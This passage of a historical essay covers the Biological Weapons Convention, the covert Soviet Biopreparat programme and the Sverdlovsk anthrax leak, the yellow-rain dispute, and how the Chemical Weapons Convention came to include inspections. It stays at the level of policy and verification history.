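This is close to a controlled comparison, because one government reviewed chemical and biological weapons in the same months and under the same public pressure, most of which concerned chemicals. It gave up biological weapons, which its own officials thought useless, and kept chemical weapons, which they thought they might need. Military value explains this outcome much better than public anger does, though public anger explains the timing of the review.

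### Toxins, and what Nixon wanted

The November decision did not settle what to do about toxins. They are chemicals, but living things make them, so officials disagreed about whether the chemical or the biological part of the policy applied. On 14 February 1970 Nixon renounced them too, whether produced by organisms or by chemical synthesis. Meselson probably influenced this decision, and Statecraft's interview with him, *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, gives him the credit for it. But Wampler's documents show that Kissinger's staff had been weighing the options since December, and that the Joint Chiefs thought only one of the toxins in stock was worth more research, so this renunciation, like the November one, gave up little.

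Some historians think the administration also wanted to stop biological weapons from spreading. In *Biological warfare* (Issues in Science and Technology), the historian Jonathan Tucker finds it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" that would let poorer countries threaten a nuclear power. On this reading, Nixon was telling other governments that biological weapons were not worth the effort. Tucker calls that message misleading because secret American field trials had shown that these weapons could kill on a huge scale.

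The motive makes sense, because a country with thousands of nuclear warheads gains nothing from a cheap alternative to them. But the staff summary of October 1969 shows little sign of it. The summary mentions that biological weapons were inexpensive and that almost any industrial nation could make them, without offering this as a reason to give them up. Its recurring arguments are political harm and lack of military use. Tucker's point about the trials still matters, because judging the weapons redundant for a nuclear superpower is much narrower than judging them useless, and the two judgements were easy to confuse.

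Nixon does not seem to have thought the treaty important. Wellerstein (2013), in *Nixon and the bomb*, quotes him dismissing it as "the silly biological warfare thing, which doesn't mean anything". Wellerstein took the quotation second-hand from *Nuclear Statecraft*, a book by the historian Francis Gavin. The Miller Center's logs of the White House tapes for 10 April 1972, the day of the signing, show that Nixon and Kissinger discussed the ceremony and that the treaty came up again in a later conversation on the same tape. The logs list only topics, so they are compatible with the remark but can't confirm it.

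The remark does fit other evidence that Nixon wanted credit for the decision and thought he was giving up very little by making it. Wellerstein also quotes him complaining, at the time of the bombing of Cambodia, that people had praised him "for all the wrong things", including germs. Wampler reports that the day after the November announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that Lyndon Johnson could never have achieved it.

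### The Soviet Union changes its mind

The American decision did not produce a treaty by itself. In September 1969 the Soviet Union and its allies had proposed their own draft, which covered both chemical and biological weapons, and they held to it for another year and a half. On 30 March 1971 they introduced a draft limited to biological weapons and toxins.

Soviet leaders left no clear public explanation, so their reasons are partly guesswork. The United States had already renounced the weapons, which made continued refusal awkward, and Moscow wanted agreements with Washington as relations improved. The new draft also required no inspections and left out the Secretary-General's investigations.

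On 5 August, little more than four months after the Soviet change, the two superpowers submitted separate but identical texts. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty in December by 110 votes to none. A telephone transcript published by the State Department shows that the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, then pressed Kissinger to get Nixon to attend the signing ceremony. The BWC opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington on 10 April 1972.

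Ratification took longer than the negotiation. Nixon sent the treaty to the Senate on 10 August 1972 (Byron 2012, *The Biological Weapons Convention Yet Another Nixon Legacy*). The Senate was considering it together with the Geneva Protocol and did not approve it until December 1974, mainly because senators and the White House disagreed over whether the Protocol covered tear gas and herbicides. The BWC entered into force on 26 March 1975.

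The BWC entered into force less than seven years after Britain's 1968 proposal, but about thirty-five years after Japan's first large attacks in 1940. Those attacks did not trigger the treaty. The United States had shielded the men responsible and had no interest in publicising what they had done. No fresh disaster forced the issue in 1969 either, which makes the BWC the best example so far for the strong form of the catch-up claim. But it supports that claim only under the demanding condition that the most powerful states already think the weapon is not worth having. The delegates at The Hague in 1899 had also agreed to give up something they did not value, and they changed their minds when war came.

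### What the treaty requires

In Article I, the core of the BWC, the parties promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The League's committees had worked out this rule, known as the general purpose criterion, in the 1930s, and Britain's 1969 draft already contained it. The article doesn't list forbidden germs, so a laboratory may keep a dangerous microbe to develop a vaccine, but a state that keeps the same microbe for an attack breaks the treaty. Article I also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed for hostile use, as the lawyer Barry de Vries points out in the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026).

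The other working articles are short:

- **Article II** gives each party nine months to destroy its stocks or divert them to peaceful purposes.
- **Article III** forbids passing the weapons to anyone or helping anyone to get them.
- **Article IV** requires each state to take whatever measures its constitution calls for to enforce the ban on its own territory.
- **Article V** commits the parties to consult each other when a problem comes up.
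- **Article VI** lets a state that suspects a breach complain to the UN Security Council, and obliges the parties to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.
- **Article XII** calls for a conference five years after entry into force to review how the treaty is working, including new developments in science.

Article IX adds a promise to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, which reassured states that had wanted a single treaty.

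The final text differed from the draft that Mulley had presented in several ways.

| | British draft, July 1969 | BWC, 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Use in war | Banned outright | No explicit ban; the Geneva Protocol continues to apply |
| Toxins | Not covered | Covered, whatever their origin |
| Research aimed at weapons | Banned | Not mentioned, though development is banned |
| Time limit for destroying stocks | Three months | Nine months |
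| Complaint of an attack | Secretary-General investigates | Security Council decides whether to investigate |

De Vries says negotiators left out a ban on use because they did not want a second rule alongside the Protocol, which also covered gas. Later review conferences declared that Article I rules out use anyway. The loss of the research ban was perhaps more serious, because it left unclear whether the early stages of a weapons programme were allowed. The change to the complaints procedure mattered most, because Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States could each use their Security Council veto to block an investigation.

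### Why nobody was to inspect

When Britain first proposed a separate treaty, its diplomats conceded that inspection in the usual sense was not possible. Making a biological weapon takes largely the same microbes and equipment as ordinary medicine, and a state could hide a militarily useful plant in a small building. Inspectors would have had to visit a vast number of laboratories and breweries and still judge what the owners meant to do. Britain argued that the only alternative to an imperfect ban was no ban, and that investigating alleged attacks was better than having no investigations.

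The American argument was different. The National Security Council staff had concluded that retaliating with germs would probably achieve no military objective, so the United States would keep no biological weapons whether or not the Soviet Union had them. The staff admitted that intelligence on biological weapons was poor, and called the threat "unclear, undefined and undetectable", but proof of Soviet cheating would not have changed the decision. From Washington's point of view in 1971, the treaty bound others to do what the United States had already done, and inspections would have been a heavy burden to accept for information it did not plan to act on.

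Politics also favored a ban without inspections. The Soviet Union had long treated foreign inspectors on its soil as spies, so demanding inspections would probably have ended the talks. The United States did demand them for chemical weapons, which it still valued, and those negotiations continued into the 1990s.

France abstained in the General Assembly because the treaty had no international controls, and passed its own law against biological weapons instead. China called the treaty a fraud. Neither country joined until 1984.

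The weak point in the American reasoning was the assumption that other governments shared its low opinion of biological weapons. If Soviet generals thought the weapons were useful, a treaty without inspections gave them a large advantage and no one else a way to detect it. Even friendly governments could lose track of what they had. In 1975 a Senate committee led by Frank Church found that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins in defiance of Nixon's orders to destroy them. Wampler reports that it contained enough to sicken or kill millions of people. The agency had kept the stock for about five years, even though American officials were free to look for it. Outsiders had no right to inspect the Soviet Union, where the leadership was secretly expanding its programme as the treaty took effect.

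## 1972 to 1992: the Soviet programme that the treaty did not detect

When the Soviet Union signed the BWC in April 1972, its leaders had already approved a much larger weapons programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas published the fullest history of the programme in 2012, based largely on interviews with scientists who had worked in it. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, writes that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved it at the end of 1971, at about the time the General Assembly endorsed the treaty. The official papers on the decision remain secret, and Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates it only to between 1969 and 1971.

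The programme became a violation on 26 March 1975, when the treaty entered into force. No foreign government had a witness from inside the programme until more than fourteen years later.

### Biopreparat

The older Soviet programme, which began in 1928, had belonged mainly to the army. The new one was supposed to use genetic engineering, then a new field, and for that the army needed civilian scientists. A secret decree of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, an organisation that openly made vaccines and medicines while secretly working on weapons. Most histories date its founding to 1973 or 1974.

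The Soviet Union already had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines and food supplements, and Biopreparat posed as part of it. Zilinskas writes that Biopreparat reported to the 15th Directorate, the military department in charge of biological weapons. The cover was convincing because much of it was true, since roughly half of Biopreparat's staff developed new weapons and the rest worked on cures and antidotes, according to the Federation of American Scientists, an American policy research group.

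Biopreparat was one of four main parts of the programme. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran the others. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites in all, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the sites were reserve plants, which were to start mass production only if Soviet leaders expected a major war.

Estimates of the staff are rougher. The Federation of American Scientists gives 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 institutions, plus about 10,000 in Defence Ministry laboratories. It also cites a count of at least 47 sites, and says Biopreparat alone had about 40. These figures are hard to reconcile unless some institutions had several sites. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of tens of thousands of people at about 50 sites.

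One reason is that nearly all the witnesses came from Biopreparat. In an earlier article, Zilinskas pointed out that they could describe only the ostensibly civilian part of the work. He considered the military part larger and more important. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to know how the armed forces planned to use the weapons. The programme was more secret than the Soviet nuclear programme because nuclear weapons, unlike biological ones, were legal to possess.

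Foreign intelligence services could photograph the buildings, but a photograph could not show whether a fermentation plant made medicines or weapons. Britain had conceded this difficulty when it proposed a treaty without inspections. Outsiders needed an accident or an informer to detect the programme.

### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

The accident happened in April 1979, when anthrax, a disease mainly of livestock, broke out in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of 1.2 million people about 1,400 kilometres east of Moscow. At least 64 people died. The city had a military microbiology facility, Compound 19, which belonged to the Ministry of Defence rather than to Biopreparat.

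Reports reached the Western press early in 1980. American officials suspected a leak from a weapons plant, and in March, during the BWC's first review conference in Geneva, the United States asked Moscow to explain. The Soviet government replied that people had eaten meat from infected animals. The United States could have complained to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, and no complaint followed.

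Some influential American scientists found the Soviet story believable, including Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who had lobbied Kissinger against biological weapons in 1969. Anthrax had been present among the region's livestock since before the 1917 revolution, and Soviet medical and veterinary journals published accounts of the outbreak that fitted the official version.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that two Soviet physicians who had helped to deal with the outbreak came to the United States in 1988 and presented 96 cases. They attributed 79 of these, including all 64 deaths, to eating infected meat, and the other 17 to infection through the skin. Meselson and three of his later co-authors took part in the meetings and thought the physicians had made a plausible case, though one that needed more evidence from patients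 and autopsies.

Meselson had been asking for years to send independent scientists to the city. He got permission only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and his team worked there in June 1992 and again in August 1993. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so the team had to reconstruct the outbreak from what was left:

- a list of 68 dead, with home addresses, which the Russian government had used to compensate their families
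- interviews about 43 of the people on that list and nine survivors
- grave markers in the part of a cemetery set aside for the victims
- notes on 42 autopsies by local pathologists
- hospital lists naming about 110 people whom doctors had apparently screened for anthrax.

From these the team identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. They knew both the home and the workplace of 66 of the 77, and mapped where each had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Fifty-seven of these locations fell within a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three other patients worked outside the strip but lived in it.

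Five men who lived and worked outside the affected area helped the team date the release. They had attended reserve training at an army base next to Compound 19, where classes began on the morning of Monday 2 April. Records from the city's airport showed that the wind blew along the line of the strip for most of that day. It did not blow that way again before the first recorded illness on 4 April, and it seldom did for the rest of the month. Livestock had also died of anthrax in six villages further south along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

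The map ruled out infected meat as the cause. Meat would have caused illness wherever people bought and ate it, and families who shared meals would have fallen ill together. The victims would not have been linked by where they spent one working day, nor would the cases have lined up with the wind and with dead sheep in the countryside. Autopsies also showed that the victims had breathed the disease in. The team found no victim younger than 24 and could not explain why.

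The study proved a leak and a cover-up, but not a breach of the BWC. Military officials said the compound had been working on a better vaccine, which the treaty allows, and Meselson and colleagues wrote that they still did not know what had been going on there. Some of the missing evidence came from testimony. In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who was now president of Russia and had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, said the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause". Kanatjan Alibekov, a senior Biopreparat official, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He added that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the city, but nothing in the 1994 study supports a number like that.

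American intelligence therefore had the right answer within a year, but nobody published proof until November 1994. The proof also depended on the fall of the government that was hiding the evidence, which no treaty could have arranged.

### Yellow rain

Meselson and others had some reason to be wary of American accusations. In September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US secretary of state, announced in West Berlin that the United States had physical evidence of toxin warfare in Southeast Asia. The United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal toxins to its allies in Laos and Cambodia. Hmong refugees from Laos, many of whom had fought on the American side in the Vietnam War, described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people sick. In 1982 the US government estimated that chemical and toxin attacks had killed more than 10,000 people in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan.

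Further investigation undermined the evidence. An American university laboratory had found toxins in a handful of samples, but British and US Army laboratories tested many more and could not confirm the result. Scientists who examined the yellow spots under a microscope found that they were mostly digested pollen. Meselson and the bee biologist Thomas Seeley concluded that the spots were the droppings of wild honeybees, which in that region leave their nests in large numbers to defecate. The two men were caught in a shower of these droppings on a trip to Thailand in 1984. A US government team that went back to the refugees also could not corroborate the reports of attacks.

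The United States never withdrew its charge that the Soviet Union had supplied a toxin weapon, although no physical evidence still supported it. A few researchers still believe that somebody attacked the Hmong with chemicals of some kind. Bee droppings can explain the yellow spots, but not every illness that the refugees described.

A 1984 US government report, quoted in New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, accused the Soviet Union in a single sentence of keeping an offensive biological programme and of involvement in the production, transfer and use of toxins. We now know that the programme existed, but the toxin charge was probably false. In 1984, people without access to secret intelligence had little way to tell which accusation to believe, and the weakness of the toxin charge made the other easier to dismiss. Meselson doubted both. He was right that the yellow spots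 cited as evidence of toxin attacks were bee droppings, but for several years he gave too much credit to the Soviet claim that contaminated meat had caused the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak.

The BWC had no inspectorate, so investigation was left to rival governments and to scientists who could get visas. Inspectors might have exposed the Soviet government over Sverdlovsk and cleared it over Laos.

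### The defectors and Yeltsin's admission

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Most accounts, including Leitenberg's, date this to late October, but Zilinskas gives March.

Britain and the United States kept Pasechnik's information secret, and in March 1990 they privately asked the Soviet government to close the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, President George H. W. Bush, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and their senior officials raised it with the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, or his foreign minister as many as fifteen times, by Leitenberg's count. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed. Politburo papers show that he knew about it, and that the leadership had been discussing it since November 1986 under the heading "Special Problems". At that time, the leadership planned to destroy the stocks and keep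 everything else.

The two Western governments probably stayed quiet because they needed Gorbachev for German reunification and nuclear arms cuts, and did not want to weaken him further. Leitenberg describes military officials habitually lying to him while food ran short in the cities and several republics demanded independence. Even so, these governments were the treaty's strongest supporters, and they chose not to use its complaints procedure after learning of the largest violation in its history.

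Alibekov, who later called himself Ken Alibek, was Biopreparat's first deputy chief. In December 1991 he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation. He wrote in his memoir, *Biohazard*, that until the visit he had believed the United States was still making biological weapons. He left for the United States in 1992.

Under American pressure, Yeltsin admitted early in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive programme and that it had continued until that March. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers in charge. Leitenberg says he did neither, while Zilinskas writes that Yeltsin tried to close the programme but the Ministry of Defence undermined him.

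More defectors reported that the work was continuing. In September 1992 Britain and the United States got Russia to sign the Trilateral Statement, which promised access to Russian biological facilities and return visits to British and American ones. It was the closest the BWC's parties had come to inspection. American and British teams visited several non-military sites in Russia in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams then visited British and American sites, including some owned by the drug company Pfizer. But the three governments never agreed on how to visit military laboratories, the sites that mattered most. Leitenberg writes that the Russian negotiators "ran these negotiations into the ground", and the talks ended in 1996.

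American and European programmes paid to convert Biopreparat's and the agriculture ministry's sites to civilian work, which let the foreigners involved see what was happening inside. Leitenberg is satisfied that these sites then did legitimate research and business, and that hardly anything leaked from them to other countries. The aid programmes did not reach the three main military laboratories.

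This counts against even the weak form of the catch-up claim, because the Soviet Union signed a ban and then expanded its programme. The programme finally shrank because the Soviet Union ended and there was money to convert the sites, though the treaty did give Britain and the United States a legal basis for their demands. Nobody used the weapons in war. The deadliest known accident after 1975 was at Sverdlovsk, and its toll was small for a programme of this size because of the wind direction, not because of the treaty.

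### Why the Soviet Union cheated

Some Soviet officers agreed with Nixon's advisers. Zilinskas reports that a faction in the Ministry of Defence considered the old biological programme ineffective, and unnecessary for a country with a growing nuclear arsenal. The US government accepted that argument, but the Soviet leadership sided with a scientist who wanted money for biology and a general who wanted to save his programme.

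The scientist was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev. Soviet biology was far behind the West's because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics. Until 1964, scientists could not openly teach anything but Lysenko's theories. Ovchinnikov wanted to catch up, and decided to get funds through the armed forces. People credit him with saying that nobody would pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas acknowledges that the quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed named Ovchinnikov as the most influential person behind the expansion. Several also said he had no personal interest in weapons.

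The general was Yefim Smirnov, who had directed the biological programme since the 1950s. He had few civilians to persuade, because Brezhnev disliked thinking about military questions and left them to the Ministry of Defence, which both described the threats and chose the weapons to meet them. Smirnov's case is not known to have faced a review like Nixon's.

Many of the programme's staff believed that the Americans were cheating too, and KGB officers told them so in regular briefings. When a Soviet delegation visited former American weapons buildings in August 1972, its leader complained that the tour was superficial. The suspicion was not completely wrong, because the CIA had a hidden stock, but the stock became public only in 1975, years after the Soviet decision.

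American agencies had also encouraged the belief. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to feed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement in November 1969, they sent messages claiming that a secret offensive programme was continuing, while another part of the US government was negotiating the treaty. The White House and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

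According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their history that the deception may have led to a massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. In 2014, however, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the BWC. He noted that Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention it, but this is weak evidence about a choice that leaders made fifteen years earlier. His other point, that Soviet intelligence never located an American programme, is stronger evidence. The two statements are compatible if the false reports enlarged one branch of a programme that was going to expand anyway.

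People in the Soviet laboratories probably believed that the Americans were cheating, and the leadership probably found that belief useful. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the United States had closed its programme, but had no reason to tell the people below them. Smirnov could use the claim of American cheating to win over doubters in the General Staff, who could not check it.

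Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, including the existing programme, the civilian industry that could hide a bigger one, the military's habit of copying any new Western technology, and the fear of war with the United States or China. The BWC's negotiators could not have changed most of these, but they had some influence over another factor, the high probability that the programme would stay secret. If the treaty had provided for inspections, inspectors might well have missed Biopreparat, but Soviet leaders would have had to plan for their visits, and Soviet doubters could have asked to see the American sites properly.

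### What the United States says about Russia now

The State Department (2025) assessed in its April report on arms control compliance that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme and is violating Articles I and II of the BWC. In its view, Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme, which has since "continued and evolved". American officials did not discuss this with Russia in 2024, the year the report covers.

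The public evidence does not fully support the State Department's conclusion. The department cites Russia's incomplete declarations about the Soviet past, a law that makes it a crime to disclose information about the old programme, and expensive renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, that once worked on viral weapons. These are good grounds for suspicion, but a state secretly rebuilding a purely defensive laboratory would look much the same. The department may have better evidence that is classified. Leitenberg, who had no access to classified files, wrote in 2014 that there was "no way of knowing" whether the closed laboratories were still working on weapons.

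The American position has also shifted. In 2005, the State Department charged that Russia "continues to maintain" an offensive programme (Arms Control Today, 2005). Its reports in the 2010s were less definite, but it returned to firm wording in 2021.

Russia still tells outsiders little, even about public health. In October 2026 the United States warned Moscow that it was failing its international health obligations by withholding details about the death of a worker from a plague research centre in Siberia, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Escalates Pressure On Russia Over Siberia Lab Death* (2026). Knox's *State Department requests additional information from Moscow on plague* (2026) reports that the State Department also formally requested information. The complaint concerns disease reporting, not weapons, but in 2016 Zilinskas listed Russia's anti-plague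 institutes among the places that stay closed to outsiders.

Since Vladimir Putin became acting president at the end of 1999, Russia has denied what Yeltsin admitted and maintained that the Soviet Union did only defensive research, which the BWC permits. Russia also accuses the United States and Ukraine of breaking the treaty. *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Russia's Defence Ministry cited newly declassified American papers, including a map of Ukrainian laboratories that studied plague, anthrax and other dangerous diseases. Public health laboratories in many countries study such diseases, so the map does not show that anyone was making weapons. The ministry has never opened its three main biological laboratories to foreign inspectors.

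## 1980 to 1997: how the chemical ban was agreed with inspections

Western governments accepted a ban on biological weapons without inspections in 1972, but they insisted on inspections for a chemical ban. The Soviet Union refused to admit foreign inspectors, and this disagreement blocked a treaty for the next fifteen years.

Western diplomats justified the difference by arguing that secret stocks of nerve agent, unlike germs, could matter in a war. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, which the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) prepared in early 1990 as a guide to the talks, is somewhat sceptical of this argument. It points out that armed forces thought chemical weapons useful and were reluctant to give them up. A demand that Moscow was likely to refuse would have suited them.

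In 1972 the Soviet Union and its allies proposed a chemical treaty modelled on the BWC, with no international inspections. Japan suggested in 1974 that governments start with a partial ban and add chemicals as inspection methods improved. American and Soviet negotiators held their own talks from 1976 to 1980 and agreed that the ban should cover all chemical weapons. They also agreed that one state could ask to inspect another, but the Soviet side insisted that the other state could refuse. The talks stopped as relations worsened.

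That left the Conference on Disarmament, a body of 40 states in Geneva. It decides by consensus, so any member could hold up a text. The Conference set up a working group on chemical weapons in March 1980. Two years later the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at the sites where states would destroy their declared stocks, but it still offered no way to look for undeclared ones.

In April 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft treaty under which any party could request an inspection of another's military and government sites at 48 hours' notice, and the other could not refuse. A panel of five governments, including the two superpowers, would have to start the inspection. Owners of private premises could turn inspectors away, because the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. This put the Soviet Union at a disadvantage, because the state owned all industry there,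 and in 1986 the United States extended the inspection rule to private firms that supplied a government.

A Soviet text of the time, reproduced by the Marxists Internet Archive, called the draft "the same old ploy" to prevent progress. Some American allies also thought it was too intrusive, according to a document in the Meselson Archive. Negotiators still used the draft as the basis of their "rolling text", a working draft they updated each year, with disputed passages in brackets.

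### Iraq uses gas, and few governments object

Iraq invaded Iran in 1980, and by 1984 it was using gas on a large scale to stop Iranian offensives. Both countries were parties to the Geneva Protocol. Iraq had reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and it sometimes claimed that Iran had used gas first.

In March 1984 the UN Secretary-General sent experts to Iran. They found that someone had used mustard gas and a nerve agent, probably tabun, but did not name the attacker in their report. In 1985 a Spanish doctor from the team examined Iranian soldiers in European hospitals and confirmed new attacks, again without saying who was responsible. UN teams went back in 1986, 1987 and 1988. According to UNIDIR, the evidence clearly pointed to Iraq by 1987, and the attacks were increasingly hitting civilians.

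On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town inside Iraq that Iranian forces had just entered. Most estimates of the death toll range from 3,200 to 5,000. Iraq refused to admit a UN team to investigate its attacks on Kurds, so the evidence came mainly from journalists and private organisations.

The Security Council did not devote a resolution to chemical weapons until May 1988. That August it threatened to consider sanctions against anyone who used them in future, but Iran and Iraq had already stopped fighting. The Council was cautious partly because of the UN's investigation in 1981 and 1982 of American "yellow rain" charges, which left many governments thinking that such inquiries were propaganda exercises. Interests mattered at least as much, since the Soviet Union and France were selling Iraq weapons, the United States was giving it intelligence, and none of them wanted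 Iran to win.

Even after the war, governments avoided accusing Iraq. In January 1989, 149 states met in Paris and condemned the use of chemical weapons, but they had agreed beforehand not to use the conference to put any country on trial. The ban on using them had failed again, as it had in Ethiopia, and again the violator went almost unpunished. UNIDIR warned that other countries might conclude that gas was worth having. Iranian officials had already hinted in 1987 that Iran might produce its own.

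Governments acted faster on trade. Foreign companies had supplied Iraq's weapons programme, and in 1985 a group of mostly Western countries, known as the Australia Group, began meeting to coordinate their export controls, usually at the Australian embassy in Paris. By the end of the decade the group had 20 members. They controlled exports of nine chemicals and warned their companies about a longer list of more than 40, most of which were also used to make pesticides.

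The group began work about a year after the first UN report, the quickest response to any of the gas attacks described so far. It could move quickly because it was an informal arrangement among suppliers and didn't need a treaty, ratification or Iraq's consent. Its informality also limited it, because members could disagree about what to control. Meanwhile, more countries were building their own chemical industries. UNIDIR judged that export controls would make chemical weapons more expensive to acquire but could not always stop their spread. Many developing countries objected to rules that restricted their trade while the superpowers kept their arsenals.

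### The Soviet Union accepts inspections

Soviet policy changed in 1986 and 1987 under Mikhail Gorbachev. In March 1987 the Soviet government admitted for the first time that it had chemical weapons, and in April it announced that it had stopped making them. On 6 August its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted inspections on demand, with no right of refusal.

A British compromise had prepared the way. It would have let a challenged state offer alternatives to full access, such as letting inspectors observe a building from outside or take samples around it. The Soviet Union then went further than Britain had asked by accepting the stricter American version. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted in December 1987 that this was "contrary to expectations".

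That October the Soviet Union showed some of its chemical weapons to diplomats from 51 states at Shikhany, a military site on the Volga. In December it said its stockpile was no more than 50,000 tons. NATO estimates had been as high as 300,000 tons or more, but by the end of 1989 the United States had reportedly lowered its own estimate to about 50,000.

The United States was now the more difficult negotiator. In December 1987 it began assembling a new generation of chemical shells, after an eighteen-year pause in production. Supporters of the programme had told Congress that it would press Moscow to accept inspections. The programme may have helped even before production began, since Congress approved the money in 1985. But the Soviet government said the programme would not affect its approach, and it accepted inspections before the first shell was finished. In 1989 American officials considered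 asking for the right to keep making chemical weapons after the treaty took effect.

In September 1989 Bush, by then president, offered to destroy more than 80 per cent of the American stockpile before there was a treaty, if the Soviet Union did the same. He wanted to keep the last 2 per cent until every country able to make the weapons had joined. UNIDIR observes that the main offer contained little new, because Congress had already ordered the army to destroy its old chemical weapons, which made up most of the stock. A few days before Bush's offer, the two governments had agreed to exchange data on their arsenals and to try out inspections of each other's sites. On 1 June 1990 Bush and Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop production and cut each stockpile to 5,000 tons by the end of 2002, but it never entered into force.

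In early 1991 an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Iraq still had chemical weapons, and coalition troops carried masks and protective suits, but Iraq did not use gas against them. On 13 May, about ten weeks after the fighting ended, Bush dropped the demand for a 2 per cent reserve and promised to give up chemical retaliation once the treaty was in force.

The United States, meanwhile, was retreating from intrusive inspections. Its armed forces and intelligence agencies had begun to consider what foreign inspectors might see at secret sites unrelated to chemical weapons. In July 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed a less intrusive form of the inspections that Bush had demanded in 1984.

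Australia produced a complete compromise text in March 1992, and in June the committee's German chairman, Adolf Ritter von Wagner, issued a draft that settled the remaining disputes. The Conference on Disarmament adopted the treaty on 3 September 1992.

### What the chemical industry did

American chemists had lobbied against the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s. In October 1987 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members produced about 90 per cent of basic chemicals in the United States, endorsed the new treaty. European and Japanese associations took similar positions. UNIDIR describes this as a hard choice, because companies would have to pay for extra reporting and might lose trade secrets to inspectors.

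The companies had a strong interest in how the inspections would work. Negotiators, few of whom had run a chemical plant, needed to know what a plant's records could show and how much an inspector had to see. In 1988 the conference therefore asked governments to hold trial inspections at home. The United States held one at a private plant in February 1989, and the Soviet Union and many other countries also held trials. That September, at a conference in Canberra, representatives of the world's chemical industry jointly endorsed a ban for the first time.

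The industry also used its position to limit the checks. The American association said no system of routine inspection could be foolproof, opposed widening the one under discussion, and pressed for protection of confidential information, which it got in a separate annex. Routine inspectors would also concentrate on the relevant plant within a large site and leave the rest alone. These limits make it somewhat easier to hide a violation, but a stricter system might have lost the support of the industry and, with it, the support of several parliaments.

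### Was it the disaster or the end of the Cold War?

Accounts of the treaty disagree about what produced it. The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Evolution of the norm against chemical weapons* attributes the faster progress in the late 1980s to the gas attacks in the Iran–Iraq War. Walker (2022), who worked on arms control at the British Foreign Office from 1985, says in *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making* that the end of the Cold War helped "in part".

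The order of events favours the Cold War explanation. The UN confirmed in March 1984 that gas had been used, yet the talks made only modest progress that year and the next. The Soviet Union accepted inspections in August 1987, seven months before Halabja. It was also opening its missile sites in the same period, which Iraq's use of gas cannot explain. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was the first disarmament agreement to include routine inspections, according to the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. Outrage should have had its greatest effect after Halabja and the Paris conference, but the talks made no significant progress in the first part of the 1989 session.

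Iraq's attacks did affect what the superpowers wanted. Press and intelligence reports in the late 1980s said that ten to twenty other countries had chemical weapons. Many of these reports were unconfirmed, but they gave Washington and Moscow a reason to want a ban that would bind everyone else. Their own chemical weapons were also becoming less valuable to them. The American shell was behind schedule, a new bomb had technical problems, and several European allies refused to have chemical weapons on their territory.

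The causes are harder to separate in 1991. Von Wagner wrote in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992) that "a real sense of urgency" had developed only since the previous year. Bush's concessions followed the Gulf War closely enough to suggest a link, and the war had just shown that the United States could defeat a chemically armed enemy without using gas. But the Soviet Union was also collapsing that year, and governments could not know how long its successors would cooperate. On balance, the end of the Cold War broke the deadlock over inspections, and Iraq helps explain why governments then hurried to finish.

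### How the CWC works

The CWC bans the development, production, possession, transfer and use of chemical weapons, and it allows no reservations. Like the BWC, it defines these weapons by the general purpose criterion. Walker stresses that negotiators wrote the treaty's three lists of chemicals, called schedules, to direct the inspectors' work. A chemical that is on none of the lists can still be illegal as a weapon.

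| Category | What it covers | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | War agents and related chemicals with little or no peaceful use | A limit of one tonne per state, for research, medicine or protection; strict inspection |
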